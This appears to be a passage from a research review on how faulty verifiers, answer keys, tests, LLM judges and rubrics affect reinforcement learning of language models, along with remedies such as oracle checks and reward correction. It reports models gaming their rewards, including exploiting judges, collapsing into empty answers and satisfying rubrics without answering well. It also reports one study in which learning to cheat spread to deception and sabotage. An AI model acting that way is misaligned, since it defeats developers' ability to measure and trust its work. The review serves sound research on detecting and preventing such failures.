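Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, appear to contradict the claim that an imperfect verifier is good enough. They re-examined a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B had learned almost as much from an answer key that was supposed to be entirely wrong as from a correct one. The key consisted of answers the model itself had produced and that had been marked wrong. But 16.4% of them were right, and had been marked wrong mostly because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or a matcher had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

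Zhu and Kang found that training on wrong answer keys left accuracy on MATH-500 9 points below training on correct ones. The model did no better than when it was rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong keys did less harm. With 10% of the keys wrong, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 1.5 points lower.

Errors from random noise can cancel out during training. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so correct verdicts outweighed reversed ones on average. A wrong key, however, produces the same error every time. Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong and the matcher is otherwise perfect. J is still high when averaged over the whole set, but on each problem with a wrong key, the TPR is zero and the FPR is above zero. J is therefore negative on those problems, and training steadily reinforces one particular wrong answer. The policy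 finds that answer easily if the key came from one of the policy's own habitual mistakes.

Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracies 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected set.

Errors in software tests can do less harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 study by Zhang in which gaps in the MBPP tests raised the training reward by about 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The undeserved reward didn't grow over 800 steps, likely because each gap let through a different bug. A program that counts the multiples of 15 twice might pass weak tests on one exercise, but the same bug wouldn't help on an exercise about sorting names. Training therefore can't reinforce one bug across all the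 exercises, as it could with writing "python", which was rewarded on every sum.

A rise in training reward can mean that the model is improving, exploiting its verifier, or gaining reward from harmless changes that don't make its answers more correct. To tell which, a developer has to measure correctness separately.

### Matchers, judges and rubrics as rewards

Before verifiable rewards became common, developers mostly trained language models against learned reward models. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied over-optimisation by optimising a policy against one reward model and using a second as a stand-in for the truth. After enough optimisation, the score from the first model kept rising while the score from the second fell. Answer matchers and tests appealed to developers partly because they seemed much harder to exploit.

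A 2025 study by Huang and colleagues compared matchers with language-model judges. According to Egashira and colleagues' summary, the judges were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit, which led to worse models after training. Gupta and Joshi add that the matcher's false rejections limited how much the policy learned, while the reward from a judge trained for the task diverged from the true reward at around step 450. A verifier that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning was not exploited.

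Greater accuracy on a fixed test set may add little in training. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a model trained to compare answers, was far more accurate than the matcher Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. But in one study they cite, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced their tests with judges that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%, close to the 90.0% it reached with real tests. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4%, then fell to 65.2% while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one accepted more of the failing ones. The pattern is consistent with over-optimisation,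 though a single run with each judge can't show exactly what the policy exploited.

Some policies stop answering altogether. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of one policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:" during training against one of the judges that accept answers with no content. In another experiment in their survey, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

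#### When the rubric is the problem

A policy trained against a rubric can exploit the criteria as well as the judge's mistakes. In the ibuprofen example, even with a better judge, it could learn to write three pages that meet every criterion but that no patient would read.

Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) compared a training judge's verdicts with those of a panel of stronger models. According to Gupta and Joshi, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical questions and 19.8% on science questions. As training on the medical questions continued, the share of the policy's newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%.

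There was no such trend with a strong judge. But when the researchers asked judges to compare answers without a rubric, the judges preferred the original model's answer to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had become better at meeting the criteria but, in these judges' view, worse at answering the question. The rubric-free judges have biases too, so patients or doctors might not agree with them. Still, the result suggests that using a better judge may not solve the larger problem.

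Rubrics can work better for training when they are written with a reference answer. In another study in the survey, policies trained on such rubrics scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while policies trained on rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0.

### Effects beyond the task

Training on a bad reward can affect behaviour on other tasks. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025, Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests and then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in unrelated evaluations. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this spread, even though the model still cheated.

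Random errors can also damage other abilities. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama 3.2 3B, which Cai and colleagues trained on mathematics with noisy rewards, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on a set of school science questions.

One model can also pass cheating on to another. Developers often train a model on another model's worked solutions before reinforcement learning. In an experiment from the same survey, only 1.2% of these solutions contained cheating, but two of the six models trained on them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without this earlier training, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance stopped improving but didn't collapse.

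### Remedies and their costs

The first two rows of this table come from the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, and the others from studies in the Gupta and Joshi survey.

| Remedy | Measured benefit | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle verifier on every tenth step | turned plateaus into delays | needs an oracle; didn't prevent collapse |
| Oracle verifier on every second step | prevented collapse | needs an oracle for half of the training |
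| TinyV rechecks the matcher's rejections | 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% more time per step |
| Matcher first, then a model-based verifier (Huang and colleagues) | 2.3 points | 25.7% more training time |
| Repairing the 18 leakiest test suites in MBPP | removed about half of the undeserved reward | 16 sample programs per task to find the leaks |
| Retraining a judge on known tricks | prevented all eight collapses | new tricks still fooled it 9% to 31% of the time |

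#### Occasional oracle checks

The oracle steps usually don't stop the policy from using the trigger, and the flawed verifier ends up accepting everything. The steps it scores then produce no advantages, so the policy learns only from the oracle steps, where it also has to get the sum right. A developer who uses the oracle on a tenth of the steps still has to run the rest, though the policy eventually learns little from them. The method also requires an oracle, which Lean can sometimes provide for mathematics, as in JURY-RL, but which nobody has for a strategy memo.

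#### Hybrid verifiers

Hybrid verifiers such as TinyV correct false negatives by having a language model recheck answers that a matcher rejects. False negatives were the less dangerous kind of error in most of these experiments, which may be why the gains are only two or three points. In training, a policy could also learn to write wrong answers that the matcher rejects but the language model accepts.

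#### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows the error rates, some algebra can undo the average effect of random errors. The average observed reward is FPR + J × (true reward), so

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J.

GRPO would cancel this correction by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so developers have to apply a correction after that step. A small J also magnifies chance variation. Cai and colleagues developed a version that needs only the false negative rate, which they estimated by sending about a tenth of the matcher's rejections to a small model. Gupta and Joshi report that it improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

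Zhu and Kang tested this correction on wrong answer keys, and it failed even when they supplied the true error rates. With half the keys wrong, no algorithm they tried did better than plain GRPO, and all scored more than 3 points below training on correct keys. The correction assumes the same error rates for every problem, but here all the errors fall on the problems with wrong keys.

#### Repairing keys, tests and specifications

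When the errors are in the data, the most direct remedy is to correct them. Doing this by hand takes a lot of work. For the database queries, one researcher corrected each example and a second checked the correction. Repairs can be much cheaper if a program can confirm them. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Formal specifications need the same care, as Tan's Dafny experiments showed.

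#### Measuring errors on the model's own outputs

A verifier's error rates change as the policy changes, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. They also recommend tracking a trusted measure of correctness alongside the training reward. In Plesner and colleagues' run with the small judge, this comparison revealed the problem, because the score from real tests fell while the judge's reward rose.

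Labelling takes the most work. If people examine 100 wrong answers and find that the verifier accepted none of them, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.3% takes about 1,000 wrong answers, again with none accepted, and the developer needs a new sample whenever the policy has changed much. For work that people can't judge reliably, the labels themselves would be doubtful.

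### Mostly Qwen, mostly mathematics

The Gupta and Joshi survey includes 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. Few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Several important results come from one run or one pair of policy and judge.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and testing it on MATH-500 can make a poor verifier look adequate, because the model can improve with almost any reward. In one study, random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that Qwen had already seen the benchmark. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete the text of 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

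Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for long agent tasks. The evidence on these verifiers comes from audits, which show that an agent could exploit a verifier but can't show how often training would lead it to do so.
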